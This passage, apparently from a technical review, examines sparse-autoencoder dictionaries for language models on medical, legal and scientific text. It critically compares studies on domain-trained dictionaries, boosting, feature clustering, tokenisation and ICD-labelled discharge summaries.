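The most direct test of the capacity argument in medicine is *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025), from the London company Parsed. The team trained JumpReLU dictionaries on layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical question-and-answer items (roughly 50 million tokens). They tried seven widths for the 9B model, from 16,384 (2¹⁴) to 1,048,576 (2²⁰), and two for the 2B model, 16,384 and 65,536. The target L0 rose from 20 for the narrowest dictionaries to about 650 for the widest. They then compared their dictionaries with Gemma Scope on medical text.

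The dictionaries trained on medical text explained about 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's at every L0. They also had higher loss recovered, meaning the model predicted medical text better from their reconstructions. Neither set of dictionaries systematically shrank the activations, so shrinkage doesn't explain the gap.

O'Neill and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini describe features and tested the descriptions by detection. Features from their own dictionary include one for infectious mononucleosis, one for fractures of the femur and one for taste. Their examples from Gemma Scope include the word "often", forms of "get" and the articles "a" and "an". They don't explain how they chose the examples, and both lists include features that don't fit this contrast between medical topics and common words. The medical dictionary also has a feature for exceptions and inclusions such as "except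 for", and another for the word fragment "lapse", which is active on both a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus. Gemma Scope has one for medical imaging. The listed features of both dictionaries score above 0.9 on F1, a measure that combines how many active passages the judge finds with how many of its guesses are right. By this measure, the common words are as easy to describe as the medical topics.

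The measurements are also weak evidence about rare concepts, which were the reason for training a medical dictionary. Variance explained is an average over tokens, so a feature for a disease mentioned once in a million tokens barely changes it, as the capacity argument itself implies. Most of a 15 to 20% gain must therefore come from patterns that are common in the medical collection. The interpretability test excluded the rarest features, those with fewer than 250 examples in 49 million tokens. A better test would list diseases by frequency, as Templeton and colleagues did with chemical elements, and count how many have a feature in each dictionary.

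### Analysing what a dictionary leaves out

O'Neill and colleagues' other argument concerns the reconstruction error. Researchers call the unexplained part of activations *dark matter*, and Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, developed a way to divide it. If a dictionary has no direction for heart failure, its error on each token about heart failure will contain that direction, in proportion to how strongly the activation does. A linear map from activations to errors can learn to predict this part of the error. Errors that arise because a feature's score fell just below its threshold don't follow such a simple rule.

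The analysis starts with the error on each token, $e = x - \hat{x}$. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear probe that predicts the squared length of $e$ from $x$, which shows whether the activation reveals how badly the dictionary will do. They then fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the whole error vector. Finally, they added this prediction to the reconstruction and measured what remained unexplained:

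$$\text{nonlinear error} = 1 - R^2\left(x,\ \hat{x} + Bx\right)$$

The fit used 150,000 activations and the scores came from another 97,000, so memorisation cannot account for the results. Across dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the probe explained 70 to 95% of the variance in the error's length, as measured by $R^2$, and the matrix explained 15 to 72% of the variance in the error vector itself. Much of the error therefore has the simple structure that missing features would produce.

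On medical text, O'Neill and colleagues found that their dictionaries' errors were less predictable than Gemma Scope's on both measures. They concluded that training on medical text had captured most of the linear structure, and that dictionaries of reasonable size can learn every feature a field needs.

The evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. O'Neill and colleagues also found that the nonlinear error was *higher* for their dictionaries, and describe the remaining error as smaller but more purely nonlinear. By the formula, however, nonlinear error is a share of the activations' total variance, not of the remaining error. It is roughly

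$$\text{nonlinear error} \approx \text{unexplained share} \times (1 - R^2_{error})$$

where $R^2_{error}$ is the share of the error that the matrix predicts. Suppose a general-purpose dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and the matrix predicts 60% of that. Its nonlinear error is 12%. If a medical dictionary leaves 15% unexplained and the matrix predicts 10% of that, its nonlinear error is 13.5%. The medical dictionary has halved the total error but has slightly more of the kind that is hard to remove. That remainder matters to the model, since Engels and colleagues found that linear and nonlinear errors harm next-token prediction in proportion to their size.

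The comparison also depends on the dictionaries' settings. Engels and colleagues found that the error vector becomes less linearly predictable as width and L0 increase, even when the training text stays the same, so a fair comparison must match both settings.

### Would the gain carry over to hospital notes?

Of the roughly 195,000 items in O'Neill and colleagues' collection, 183,000 (about 94%) come from MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Another 10,200 come from the US medical licensing exam. O'Neill and colleagues put every item into the same format, with the question, options and answer in one string, so that the dictionary would need fewer features for layout. But a dictionary trained on nearly 200,000 items in one format may reconstruct them well for reasons that have little to do with medicine, and Gemma Scope did not have that advantage.

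The paper describes no separate test set, so some of the gain could also come from overfitting to particular questions. The risk is greatest for the widest dictionary, which had only about 47 training tokens per feature. The feature descriptions were also written and tested on the same collection. The paper's discussion section states that the medical features allow more precise steering, but its results and six appendices contain no steering experiment.

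Hospital notes contain abbreviations, drug lists, copied paragraphs and findings not yet explained, whereas an exam question gives selected facts that lead to one answer. Two later studies suggest that a general-purpose dictionary may already work for some medical material. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied Gemma Scope 2 to MedGemma-4B, Google's medical version of a Gemma model, using 100 medical and 100 general prompts. The dictionary left 0.28% of the variance unexplained on the medical prompts and 0.26% on the general ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a new dictionary on a medically fine-tuned model, and its directions for diagnostic chapters were close to those from the general-purpose dictionary.

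The very small errors on MedGemma call for some caution, because *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reports larger ones, about 14% for Gemma Scope 2 on related Gemma models and 34% for Qwen-Scope at one layer of Qwen3-8B. Differences in layers, prompts and baselines could contribute to the gap. The comparison between medical and general prompts is more informative because it holds the dictionary and the measure fixed, but an average over 100 prompts could still hide poor performance on rare diseases. The close agreement on diagnostic chapters has a similar limit, since chapters such as circulatory disease are common categories that a general-purpose dictionary should capture.

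Dictionaries can be trained on real clinical notes. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports training them on 200,000 notes from MIMIC, a database of hospital records, for about 410 million training tokens, roughly eight times as many as O'Neill and colleagues used. However, the language models were small encoders, which process text but do not generate it. O'Neill and colleagues propose moving to more than 2 billion medical tokens.

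Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of their comparison as of October 2026. A convincing replication would need dictionaries of the same width and L0, trained on equal amounts of web text, medical exam questions, hospital notes and exam questions from other fields. If the dictionary trained on history and geography exams also beat the web-text dictionary on medical exams, the exam format would explain part of the gain. The main test would use notes from patients who do not appear in the training text, preferably at another hospital. Researchers would compare how well the language model predicts those notes from each dictionary's reconstructions, and how well single features separate a rare diagnosis from similar ones. They would also need to repeat the training with several random starting points, because the same text can produce different features each time.

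### Fine-tuning on retrieved text

Training a dictionary from scratch takes a lot of compute, and a field may not have enough text for it. An earlier paper, *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024), tried to specialise an existing dictionary instead. The researchers took a small sample of text from the field, searched a large general corpus for similar passages and continued training the dictionary on what they found. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens from research papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text, then used that text to fine-tune a dictionary of 16,384 features for the first-generation Gemma 2B.

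The baseline was the same starting dictionary trained further on the whole web corpus, which separates the benefit of physics text from that of extra training. At the same L0, the model predicted physics papers better with the specialised dictionary. Retrieving texts by similarity of meaning worked better than matching keywords, which did especially badly when the test was on physics instructions instead of papers. Training repeatedly on the small sample itself improved results on papers but worsened them on instructions, apparently because the dictionary had adapted to the format of the papers. A dictionary trained on exam questions could fail on hospital notes for the same reason.

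Muhamed and colleagues measured coverage of rare concepts by looking at which words each feature makes the model more likely to produce. The specialised dictionary's features covered more of the rare words in physics papers, many of them physics terms. This coverage is a more direct test of the capacity argument than average error, although it counts words rather than concepts.

Better reconstruction did not make the features easier to interpret, however. Descriptions of the specialised features predicted their activity no better than descriptions of the baseline's features did. Muhamed and colleagues got an improvement only after changing the loss. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over tokens, so it tolerates large errors on a few rare ones. Their *tilted* loss gives those tokens more weight:

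$$L_t = \frac{1}{t}\,\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on token $i$, and $t$ sets the strength of the tilt. If three common tokens each have a loss of 1 and a rare token has a loss of 9, the ordinary average is 3, but the tilted loss with $t = 1$ is about 7.6. As $t$ grows, the tilted loss approaches 9, the largest loss, so training has to reduce the loss on the rare token. Features trained this way covered more rare words, and their descriptions predicted their activity better. They were also broader, which makes them less suitable for precise interventions, and training with the tilted loss can be slower and less stable.

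Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether specialised features were useful for a task. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses women, then removed features related to gender. On a balanced test set, accuracy for the group with the lowest score was 76.0% with the general-purpose dictionaries and 88.5% with the specialised ones. The simple extra step of retraining the classifier after the removal raised these figures to 89.0% and 89.5%, which nearly eliminated the specialised dictionaries' large advantage.

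These tests all used text from the subject of interest, so they don't show how well the specialised dictionaries work on other text. Fine-tuning changes the existing features, so a dictionary that gets better at physics may get worse at other subjects.

### Training a second dictionary on the errors

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, avoid this problem by leaving the original dictionary unchanged. They run text from the field through it, compute the error $e = x - \hat{x}$, and train a second, smaller autoencoder to predict that error from the activation:

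$$\hat{e} = W^{res}_{dec}\,\sigma(W^{res}_{enc}\,x + b^{res}_{enc})$$

The final reconstruction is $\hat{x} + \hat{e}$. The small decoder has no constant term, so it adds nothing when none of its features is active. It should therefore add little to the reconstruction of text from outside the field.

In the toy example from the first section, suppose the dictionary has a feature for hospital notes but none for heart failure. For the activation (3.0, 5.0, 2.1), the hospital-note feature at a strength of 5.0 gives (3.0, 4.0, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 1.0, 2.1) and a squared error of 5.41. A second autoencoder that learned the heart-failure direction, (0, 0.6, 0.8), could add it at a strength of 2.28. This would reduce the squared error to 0.21 without changing the hospital-note feature.

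Koriagin and colleagues tested the method on chemistry, United Nations debates and Russian text, using their own dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B and one from Llama Scope. Each second autoencoder had 1,024 features, with about five active per token, and was trained on a billion tokens. With the Qwen dictionary, variance explained rose from 0.571 to 0.716 on chemistry, from 0.693 to 0.774 on the debates and from 0.455 to 0.725 on Russian. With the Llama Scope dictionary, it rose from 0.551 to 0.702 on chemistry. On general text, variance explained and prediction loss both changed by less than 1%.

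They compared boosting with other ways of adapting the Qwen dictionary to chemistry. One, "added features", trains 1,024 new features inside the original dictionary while the old ones stay fixed. Another, "stitching", fine-tunes a copy of the dictionary and moves the 1,024 features that changed most into the original.

| Method | Variance explained, chemistry | Variance explained, general text | L0, chemistry | L0, general text |
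|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.571 | 0.719 | 47 | 50 |
| Boosting | 0.716 | 0.719 | 52 | 50 |
| Added features | 0.726 | 0.714 | 56 | 52 |
| Stitching | 0.590 | 0.715 | 49 | 50 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.837 | 0.448 | 50 | 95 |

Boosting and added features give nearly the same result, so training on the error isn't essential to the improvement. Boosting's main advantage is that it activates fewer features and changes the reconstruction of general text less. It is also modular. With the autoencoders for all three fields attached at once, variance explained was still 0.711 on chemistry and 0.712 on general text.

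Full fine-tuning works by far the best on chemistry text, but it makes the dictionary much worse on general text, where almost twice as many features activate yet explain far less. This matters for the search methods in the previous section, which look for features that are active on a field's text and inactive elsewhere. A fully fine-tuned dictionary might activate its chemistry features on general text because it no longer represents that text properly. Boosting is therefore safer for finding domain features by comparison. A researcher who only wants to analyse chemistry text could use the fine-tuned dictionary and keep the original for everything else.

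The chemistry results may make all of these methods look better than they are, because the text is unusually predictable. It comes from CAMEL, a project built on conversations between language models. Even with the unadapted dictionary's reconstructions inserted, the Qwen model's prediction loss was 0.935 on chemistry, compared with 2.385 on general text. Research papers written by chemists might be harder to reconstruct.

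Koriagin and colleagues also tested descriptions of what the new chemistry features respond to. These averaged 0.75 on detection, compared with 0.67 for a random sample of features from the original dictionary. But they tested the chemistry features on chemistry texts and the original ones on web text, so the difference in scores could come from the texts rather than the features. In a sample of five new features, some were far from anything in the original dictionary. For example, the closest match to a feature for hydrogen chemistry was one for personal relationships. Others had a plausible match, such as a feature for chemical energy values whose closest match responds to terms for chemical reactions.

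Boosting still needs a lot of text. With fewer than 100 million training tokens, the second autoencoder reduced variance explained on general text by up to 31%, because its poorly formed features became active where they didn't belong. This loss became negligible only after about 200 million tokens. O'Neill and colleagues' collection had 50 million. A field with that little text would need either several passes over it, with the risk that the autoencoder learns the text's format, or more text retrieved from a general corpus.

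## Do medical, legal and scientific texts activate different features?

Texts from different fields activate partly different features of the same dictionary, but published comparisons show this mainly for broad contrasts, such as code and mathematics against ordinary prose. Most searches for domain features compare one field with general text, which can also pick out features for formal writing. Researchers have to compare several fields within one dictionary to distinguish features for a field from features for formal writing.

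### Features that are active together

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped the 16,000 features of a Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, without choosing any fields in advance. The texts were 50,000 documents from The Pile, a public collection that includes code, court opinions, chat logs and research papers. They divided each document into 256-token blocks, used at most four blocks per document, and counted how often each pair of features was active in the same block. Two features can therefore count as active together because they respond to the same subject or type of document, even if they never respond to the same token.

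Raw counts would favour features that are active everywhere. Li and colleagues tried five measures that adjust for this, and the *phi coefficient* best matched the similarity of the features' directions:

$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00} - m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}}$$

Here $m_{11}$ is the number of blocks in which both features are active, $m_{00}$ the number in which neither is, and $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ the numbers in which only one is. If two features are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks and overlap in 50, their phi coefficient is 0.44. If they are each active in 900 blocks and overlap in 810, exactly as chance predicts, it is 0. *Jaccard similarity*, another of the five measures, divides the number of blocks with both features by the number with at least one. It is 0.33 for the first pair and 0.82 for the second, so it ranks the pair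 that overlaps only by chance higher.

A clustering algorithm then split the features into a preset number of groups, which Li and colleagues call "lobes". With two lobes, one was active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue, including chat and parliamentary proceedings, and one for scientific papers. Three lobes are too few for medicine, law and science to each have their own alongside those for code and dialogue, and the lobe descriptions don't mention medicine or law.

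The labels come from another pass over 10,000 documents. For each block, the researchers recorded which lobe had the highest proportion of its features active. This method can exaggerate the separation, because a block that activated 12% of one lobe's features and 11% of another's would count entirely towards the first.

Li and colleagues also tested whether features in the same lobe have similar directions. The match was 954 standard deviations above chance on one test and 74 on another. That rules out coincidence, but the match could still be modest, because with thousands of features even a modest match can be that far from chance. Both tests compare the features' activity with their directions, so they don't measure how well the lobes separate types of document.

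Some differences between document types may come from the dictionary. When Lieberum and colleagues inserted Gemma Scope's reconstructions into the models, prediction worsened least on a set of formulaic mathematics problems and most on European parliamentary proceedings in several languages. They suggest that the proceedings fared poorly because the training text was mostly English. A comparison of fields should therefore report reconstruction error for each field, since a field may have few active features of its own only because the dictionary represents it badly.

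### Do smaller groups match subjects?

Later studies form much smaller groups. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) scores pairs of features by mutual information, links the top 1% of pairs and searches the resulting network for densely connected communities. It keeps the 814 communities that have at least four features. Groups this small could separate cardiology from contract law, but the paper uses them to analyse training data, not to compare professional fields.

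Smaller groups do not necessarily match subjects. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) groups mathematics problems by the features they activate and compares the groups with the dataset's topic labels. Purity, the share of problems that have their group's most common label, was 0.11. Normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones, was 0.09. Some groups favoured a topic, such as limits or group theory, but groups also differed in problem format, solution length and difficulty. Groups might match whole fields better, because fields differ more in vocabulary than branches of mathematics do.

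One group of features in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has labels as different as legal principles, medical research statistics, derivatives in calculus and programming code. The paper rates its interpretation of this group as low confidence, so this example is a reason not to assume that every group has a shared subject, rather than evidence that the model links these subjects. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) compares features by the tokens around their strongest activations, and the resulting groups include ones for punctuation, code-like strings, and particular languages and domains.

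### Mapping the features of one subject

Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, choose a subject first and then map the features within it. They use a biology textbook, with textbooks on world history and physical geology as contrasts. Because all three are textbooks, the comparison should remove features for textbook prose, which a comparison with general web text would keep.

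The filter first discards features that are barely active in the biology book. It ranks the rest by how much more active they are there than in the contrast books, and by how strongly they concentrate in particular chapters or subchapters. It keeps the top 30,000, out of about 131,000 in the two Gemma Scope dictionaries for layers 20 and 21. It then removes features that have no description or whose description names only a surface form. Finally, a language model uses each remaining feature's description and sentences from the biology and contrast books to assess whether the sentences show the described concept, whether the concept belongs to biology, and whether it fits biology better than the contrast text.

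One graph links the retained features that tend to be active in the same sentence, paragraph or chapter. A feature counts as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeds the feature's own threshold. The weight of a link is the Jaccard similarity of the two features.

A second graph links features at layer 20 to features at layer 21 for a chosen sentence. It relies on a *transcoder*, a network similar to a sparse autoencoder that predicts what a later layer will receive instead of rebuilding its own input. The weight of the link from feature $a$ to feature $b$ is

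$$F_{ab} = \sum_{\text{tokens}}\ \sum_{k}\ g_a\, A_{ak}\, t_k\, G_{bk}\, g_b$$

The terms $g_a$ and $g_b$ are 1 if the feature is active on the token and 0 otherwise, and $t_k$ is the strength of transcoder unit $k$. $A_{ak}$ measures how well feature $a$'s direction matches the input that activates the unit, and $G_{bk}$ measures how much the unit's output raises feature $b$; negative values count as zero. A link is therefore heavy only when both features are active on the same token and an active unit connects them. Winnicki and colleagues present these links as a readable summary and do not claim they show the model's unique causal structure. To test whether a link is causal, a researcher would have to switch off feature $a$ and check whether feature $b$ weakened.

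A language model also labels the links, using sentences that activate both features and sentences that activate only one. In one case, a feature described as "yellow" was linked to one for national parks. The sentences that activated both were mostly about Yellowstone, which a reader could not have learned from the feature's description alone.

The first graph matches the book's organisation well when it is built from sentences or paragraphs. With sentences, 87% of its link weight joins features most associated with the same chapter. The figure is 81% for paragraphs and 23% for whole chapters, where even unrelated biology features can easily appear together. The pattern is weaker for distances. In the sentence graph, features from the same chapter are on average 0.83 times as far apart as features from different chapters.

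Part of this agreement comes from the filter, which favours features that concentrate in particular chapters. A graph of such features would tend to follow the chapters even if its links revealed little else. Winnicki and colleagues acknowledge that chapter statistics enter the filter, but their table of scores includes no baseline, such as a graph of randomly chosen active features or a graph of the book's words. The choice of contrasts also limits what "biology" means here, because history and geology have little to do with the human body. A feature for blood pressure would pass the filter whether it belonged to biology or to medicine.

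### Terms split into several tokens

The Yellowstone case shows that a feature can respond to part of a name instead of the thing named. Professional vocabulary makes this more likely because tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, often split specialist terms. According to *KL3M Tokenizers* (2025), "certiorari", a higher court's order to review a case, takes three tokens in GPT-4o and four in Llama 3. The bankruptcy citation "11 U.S.C. § 362(a)" takes ten tokens in GPT-4o and eleven in Llama 3. In radiology reports, a general tokenizer averages 2.7 tokens per word, according to *Specialised or Generic?* (2025). In an example from *MedEIR* (2025), one tokenizer splits "ibuprofen" into "ib", "up", "ro" and "fen".

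A model that reads from left to right often can't identify such a word until its last piece, so a feature for ibuprofen might be active only on "fen". If a 200-token note mentions the drug once and the feature reaches a strength of 8 on that piece, its average over the note is 0.04. Ranking features by average strength would therefore place it below a feature for hospital notes that has a strength of 0.5 on every token, favouring the document type over the drug. Ranking by strongest activation, as Winnicki and colleagues do, would reverse the order.

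Features can also respond to recurring parts of words. *Infusing clinical knowledge into tokenisers for language models* (2024) notes that "-itis", "-pathy" and "-penia" are common in names of diseases, and "-ol" and "-tine" in names of drugs. A feature for "-itis" would look medical and separate medical from legal text quite well, but it would not distinguish arthritis from hepatitis. The "lapse" feature in O'Neill and colleagues' medical dictionary is a real example.

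Splitting words may affect the model as well as the dictionary. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that models generally do better on a range of language tasks when the input contains no split words. If the model represents a split term less clearly, a better dictionary won't fully solve the problem.

### Words whose meaning depends on the field

"Culture" can mean bacteria grown in a laboratory or the customs of a society. In contract law, "consideration" is what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. A feature that responds to every sense of such a word doesn't reliably indicate which field a text belongs to.

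Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether features separate the senses of everyday words. They took 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, half with the same meaning and half with different meanings, and found the feature most active on that word in each sentence. The two sentences should have the same top feature if the word's meaning is the same, and not otherwise. Testing only the pairs with different meanings would not be enough, because a dictionary with random activity would almost always give different features.

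In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, dictionaries separated different meanings better from about the sixth layer onwards. Accuracy rose with dictionary width, up to about 64 features for every number in the activation. Dictionaries with TopK and JumpReLU activation functions did worse overall than those with ReLU, which is a concern because the main public suites use TopK or JumpReLU. This concern is tentative because the test used everyday, single-token words, and by default Minegishi and colleagues trained their dictionaries on sentences from the same dataset as the test.

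The choice of sentences would be crucial for professional terms. If "discharge" appears in a hospital note and in a text about batteries, the most active features could differ just because one of them marks hospital notes. The dictionary would then pass the test without separating the two meanings. A stricter test would compare meanings within one type of document. For example, it could compare the discharge of a patient with discharge from a wound, or consideration in a contract with a judge's "careful consideration". A study of professional vocabulary would need many such pairs.

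### Citations, stock phrases and rare terms

Legal and scientific documents repeat citation formats and set phrases that are many tokens long. Suppose a judgment cites the bankruptcy code 20 times, at 11 tokens each, and mentions "certiorari" once. A feature for citations could be active on 220 tokens, while one for certiorari might be active on a single token. A search that ranks features by how often they are active would easily find the citation feature but could miss the certiorari one. The citation feature is a marker of legal documents, but it would probably be inactive on a client's question about bankruptcy, which is unlikely to cite the code.

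*Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied how often features are active in retrieval models, which turn queries and documents into vectors for search. Its dictionaries had 32,768 features, 16 of them active per token. Over a large collection of web passages, the features roughly followed Zipf's law, under which the item of rank $r$ is about $1/r$ as frequent as the most common one. However, a few features were active almost everywhere, and the frequencies of the others fell less steeply than those of words. Lieberum and colleagues found a related pattern in Gemma 2 9B, where wider dictionaries had more rare features but kept a cluster of extremely frequent ones.

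If the law held exactly and the top feature were active in half of all documents, the feature of rank 10,000 would be active in 1 document in 20,000. It would have about a 5% chance of activating at least once in a sample of 1,000 documents. The number of medical or legal features that a study finds therefore depends on how much text it uses, and counts for two fields are comparable only if the samples are the same size.

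Clavié and colleagues also had a language model sort the features by type. About a third were lexical, such as one for the word "normal" in any context. Only 10% were narrow concepts, such as buying and purchasing, and most of the others covered broad topics, such as archaeology or software development. They checked 500 of the labels by hand and agreed with all 500. If dictionaries for text-generating models have a similar mix, a list of medical features will contain many more features for topics and words than for precise medical concepts. However, training for search may encourage topical features, so the proportions may differ in those models.

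### Separating field features from features of formal writing

Most of the words in a professional document are ordinary ones. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) measured the density of medical terms in three collections of documents and found it low for most documents in each. Much of what a dictionary represents in medical text must therefore be ordinary language, formal style and layout. O'Neill and colleagues list a feature for the word "overall" among their clinically relevant ones. Its examples are about oxygen binding to a protein and survival after breast cancer, but a contract or an economics paper could activate it too.

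Some features are active in fields that seem to have little in common. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) describes one in the small model Pythia-70M. It is active on 93.3% of a group of similar tokens, compared with 4.3% of tokens in general, and the group includes tokens from both mathematics problems and biomedical abstracts. A researcher comparing biomedical abstracts with casual text could easily mistake such a feature for a medical one.

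Comparing several fields at once reveals these cases. The figures below are invented and give the share of tokens on which each feature is active.

| Feature | Medical papers | Court opinions | Chemistry papers | Casual web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 5% | 6% | 0.3% |
| B | 5% | 0.2% | 4% | 0.1% |
| C | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The rates for features A, B and C are 20, 50 and 30 times as high in medical papers as in casual text, so all three look medical and B looks best. Compared with the highest rate in any other column, the medical rates are 1, 1.25 and 30 times as high, so only C is specific to medicine. A probably marks formal writing, and B marks either research papers or something that medicine and chemistry share. Testing C on another form of medical text, such as patients' questions, would help to show whether it responds to the subject or to a habit of medical authors.

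As of October 2026, nobody appears to have measured features for medicine, law and science with one protocol on one model. Li and colleagues used one dictionary for many kinds of document but divided it into only a few lobes. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) has a better design for comparing fields. It uses equal numbers of papers from eight areas of arXiv, including physics, economics and quantitative biology, with 256 test documents for each. Differences in form should matter less because every document is a research paper, but the eight areas don't include medicine or law.

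A study of all three fields would need the same forms of text from each, such as textbook chapters, exam questions, professional documents and questions from the public. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* lists details that such a study should record, including the model version, layer, data and feature selection method. The main result would be how many features are specific to each field on unseen documents and how many are shared by two or all three fields. The study would also report reconstruction error for each field and the accuracy of a word-count classifier on the same texts. The most informative comparison would test whether active features depend more on field or on form. If a medical exam question shared more active features with a legal exam question than with a hospital note, the dictionary would be responding more to form than to field.

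## Which clinical distinctions do the features capture?

Discharge summaries, the reports doctors write when patients leave hospital, let researchers look for distinctions within medicine because they share a format and each has a diagnosis from a professional coder. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested eleven open models on 8,617 summaries from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the hospital database described above. Single features often separated the seventeen diagnostic chapters well. It is less clear whether those features respond to a patient's illness or to the words doctors use to describe it.

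### Billing codes as labels

After a hospital stay, a trained coder reads the patient's documents and assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), mainly for record-keeping and billing. The codes form a hierarchy, from thousands of specific diagnoses up to broad chapters such as diseases of the digestive system. They give researchers expert labels for a very large number of notes at no extra cost.

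Vaidyanathan and colleagues grouped codes by chapter because a model may not represent thousands of fine categories. They used only each note's primary code because coders often copy secondary codes from earlier visits or add them for billing. Secondary codes do seem much less reliable. In *Potential loss of revenue due to errors in clinical coding*, a senior coder rechecked cases at a Malaysian teaching hospital and found errors in 81.3% of secondary diagnoses and 49.8% of primary ones.

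That hospital's error rate for primary codes is unusually high. *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System* found 76.4% of principal diagnoses correct in a similar setting, and cites a review with a median accuracy of 83.2% and a range from 50.5% to 97.8%. For Sweden's national register, *External review and validation of the Swedish national inpatient register* reports 85 to 95% for most diagnoses. These figures mostly concern specific codes. Chapter labels should be more accurate, because confusing two heart conditions leaves the chapter unchanged.

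Even a modest error rate limits the AUC that a feature can reach. Suppose that 10% of the notes labelled with a chapter belong elsewhere, and that 1% of the other notes belong in it. A feature that identified the true chapter perfectly would then be active on 90% of the labelled notes and 1% of the rest, for an AUC of

$$0.5 + \frac{0.90 - 0.01}{2} = 0.945$$

Using one label per note also penalizes features that detect secondary conditions. If a patient admitted with pneumonia also has heart failure, the note will discuss both but be labeled only as respiratory, so a feature that correctly detects the heart failure scores lower. To score well, a feature has to track the main reason for admission, or something that goes with it, such as the department that treated the patient.

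The paper's table of chapters also contains errors. It assigns codes 390–459 to the sense organs, but these codes are for circulatory disease, as *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding* (2020) confirms for an earlier version of the database. The later ranges are shifted in the same way. The mistake is probably in the table and not in the labels, because the table lists only 89 notes for the sense organs, whereas circulatory codes were the most common group in the earlier database. The table also has no chapter for injuries, so it is unclear what happened to notes about fractures or poisoning. Its counts add up to 9,217 instead of 8,617.

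### How well does one feature separate the chapters?

Five of the models were from the Qwen family, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, and six were from the Gemma family, with 4 or 27 billion. Three of the eleven had extra medical training. At each model's best layer, the best single features reached AUCs of 0.70 to 0.90 on the Gemma models and 0.80 to 0.92 on the Qwen models, while linear probes reached 0.90 to 0.93 on ten of the eleven. A single feature can therefore capture much of the information that a linear probe can extract.

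The difference between the two families may come from their dictionaries. The Gemma dictionaries had 16,384 features and the Qwen dictionaries had between 65,536 and 131,072, so the search had many more candidates in Qwen. The two medical Gemma models also used dictionaries trained on their non-medical parent models.

It is somewhat surprising that single features work so well for such broad categories. According to *Glyph* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to clinical images, reports and laboratory results, ordinary TopK dictionaries tend to produce narrow features and neglect broader concepts. The best "circulatory" feature might therefore respond to something that most cardiology notes contain, such as heart drugs, rather than to circulatory disease in general. Vaidyanathan and colleagues deliberately avoided generated descriptions of features, so we can't tell from their AUCs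 which of these the feature responds to.

Vocabulary may also explain their results across layers. The features separated the chapters almost as well in the earliest layers as in later ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take this to mean that the models carry the concept through the whole network. But an early layer has combined little information from surrounding words, so a feature's average activation over a note is close to a weighted count of the words in it. If cardiology and obstetrics notes simply use different words, early-layer features would be expected to separate them well. A word-count classifier trained on the same notes would show how much of the AUC can be explained by vocabulary, but the paper does not report one.

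The notes may even include the diagnosis. In the paper's classification task, the notes keep their "Discharge Diagnosis" section, and the paper mentions no separate version for the feature tests. The effect on the averages may be small, since a ten-token diagnosis is only 0.5% of a 2,000-token note. Still, repeating the test without that section would be easy and would remove the doubt.

### Do the features respond to illness, or to the length and style of a note?

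In the test mentioned in the first section, Vaidyanathan and colleagues counted how many of each chapter's ten best features were active on other texts. The table gives the range across the five Qwen models (four for chapter titles).

| Text | Features active, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Full notes from the chapter | 10.0 |
| Diagnosis name alone | 2.0–2.7 |
| Chapter title alone | 1.3–2.9 |
| Full notes from the adjacent chapter | 0.3–0.6 |
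| Short sentences on geography, sport and food | 0–0.016 |

They conclude that the features respond to the clinical narrative and not just to isolated terms. The low counts for diagnosis names and chapter titles are weak evidence for this, because texts that short may activate few features whatever their content. A feature that tracked the combined vocabulary of a cardiology note would also be inactive on "acute myocardial infarction" alone. The non-clinical sentences differ from the notes in length, style and subject, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters.

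Notes from the adjacent chapter are a much better control, because they are discharge summaries too. If the features responded to length or to the general style of hospital notes, these notes would activate nearly as many of them. The low count makes that explanation unlikely, but the features could still be responding to vocabulary or to differences in how departments write. Adjacent chapters are also only sometimes clinically related, because "adjacent" refers to their order in the ICD. Circulatory disease is next to respiratory disease, which is a hard comparison, but pregnancy is next to skin disease. A table of how often each chapter's features are active on every other chapter's notes would show which chapters the features fail to distinguish.

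The count of 10.0 for full notes is also hard to reconcile with the AUCs. If a feature is active on every note in its chapter, its AUC cannot be lower than the share of other notes on which it is inactive:

$$\text{AUC} \geq 1 - f$$

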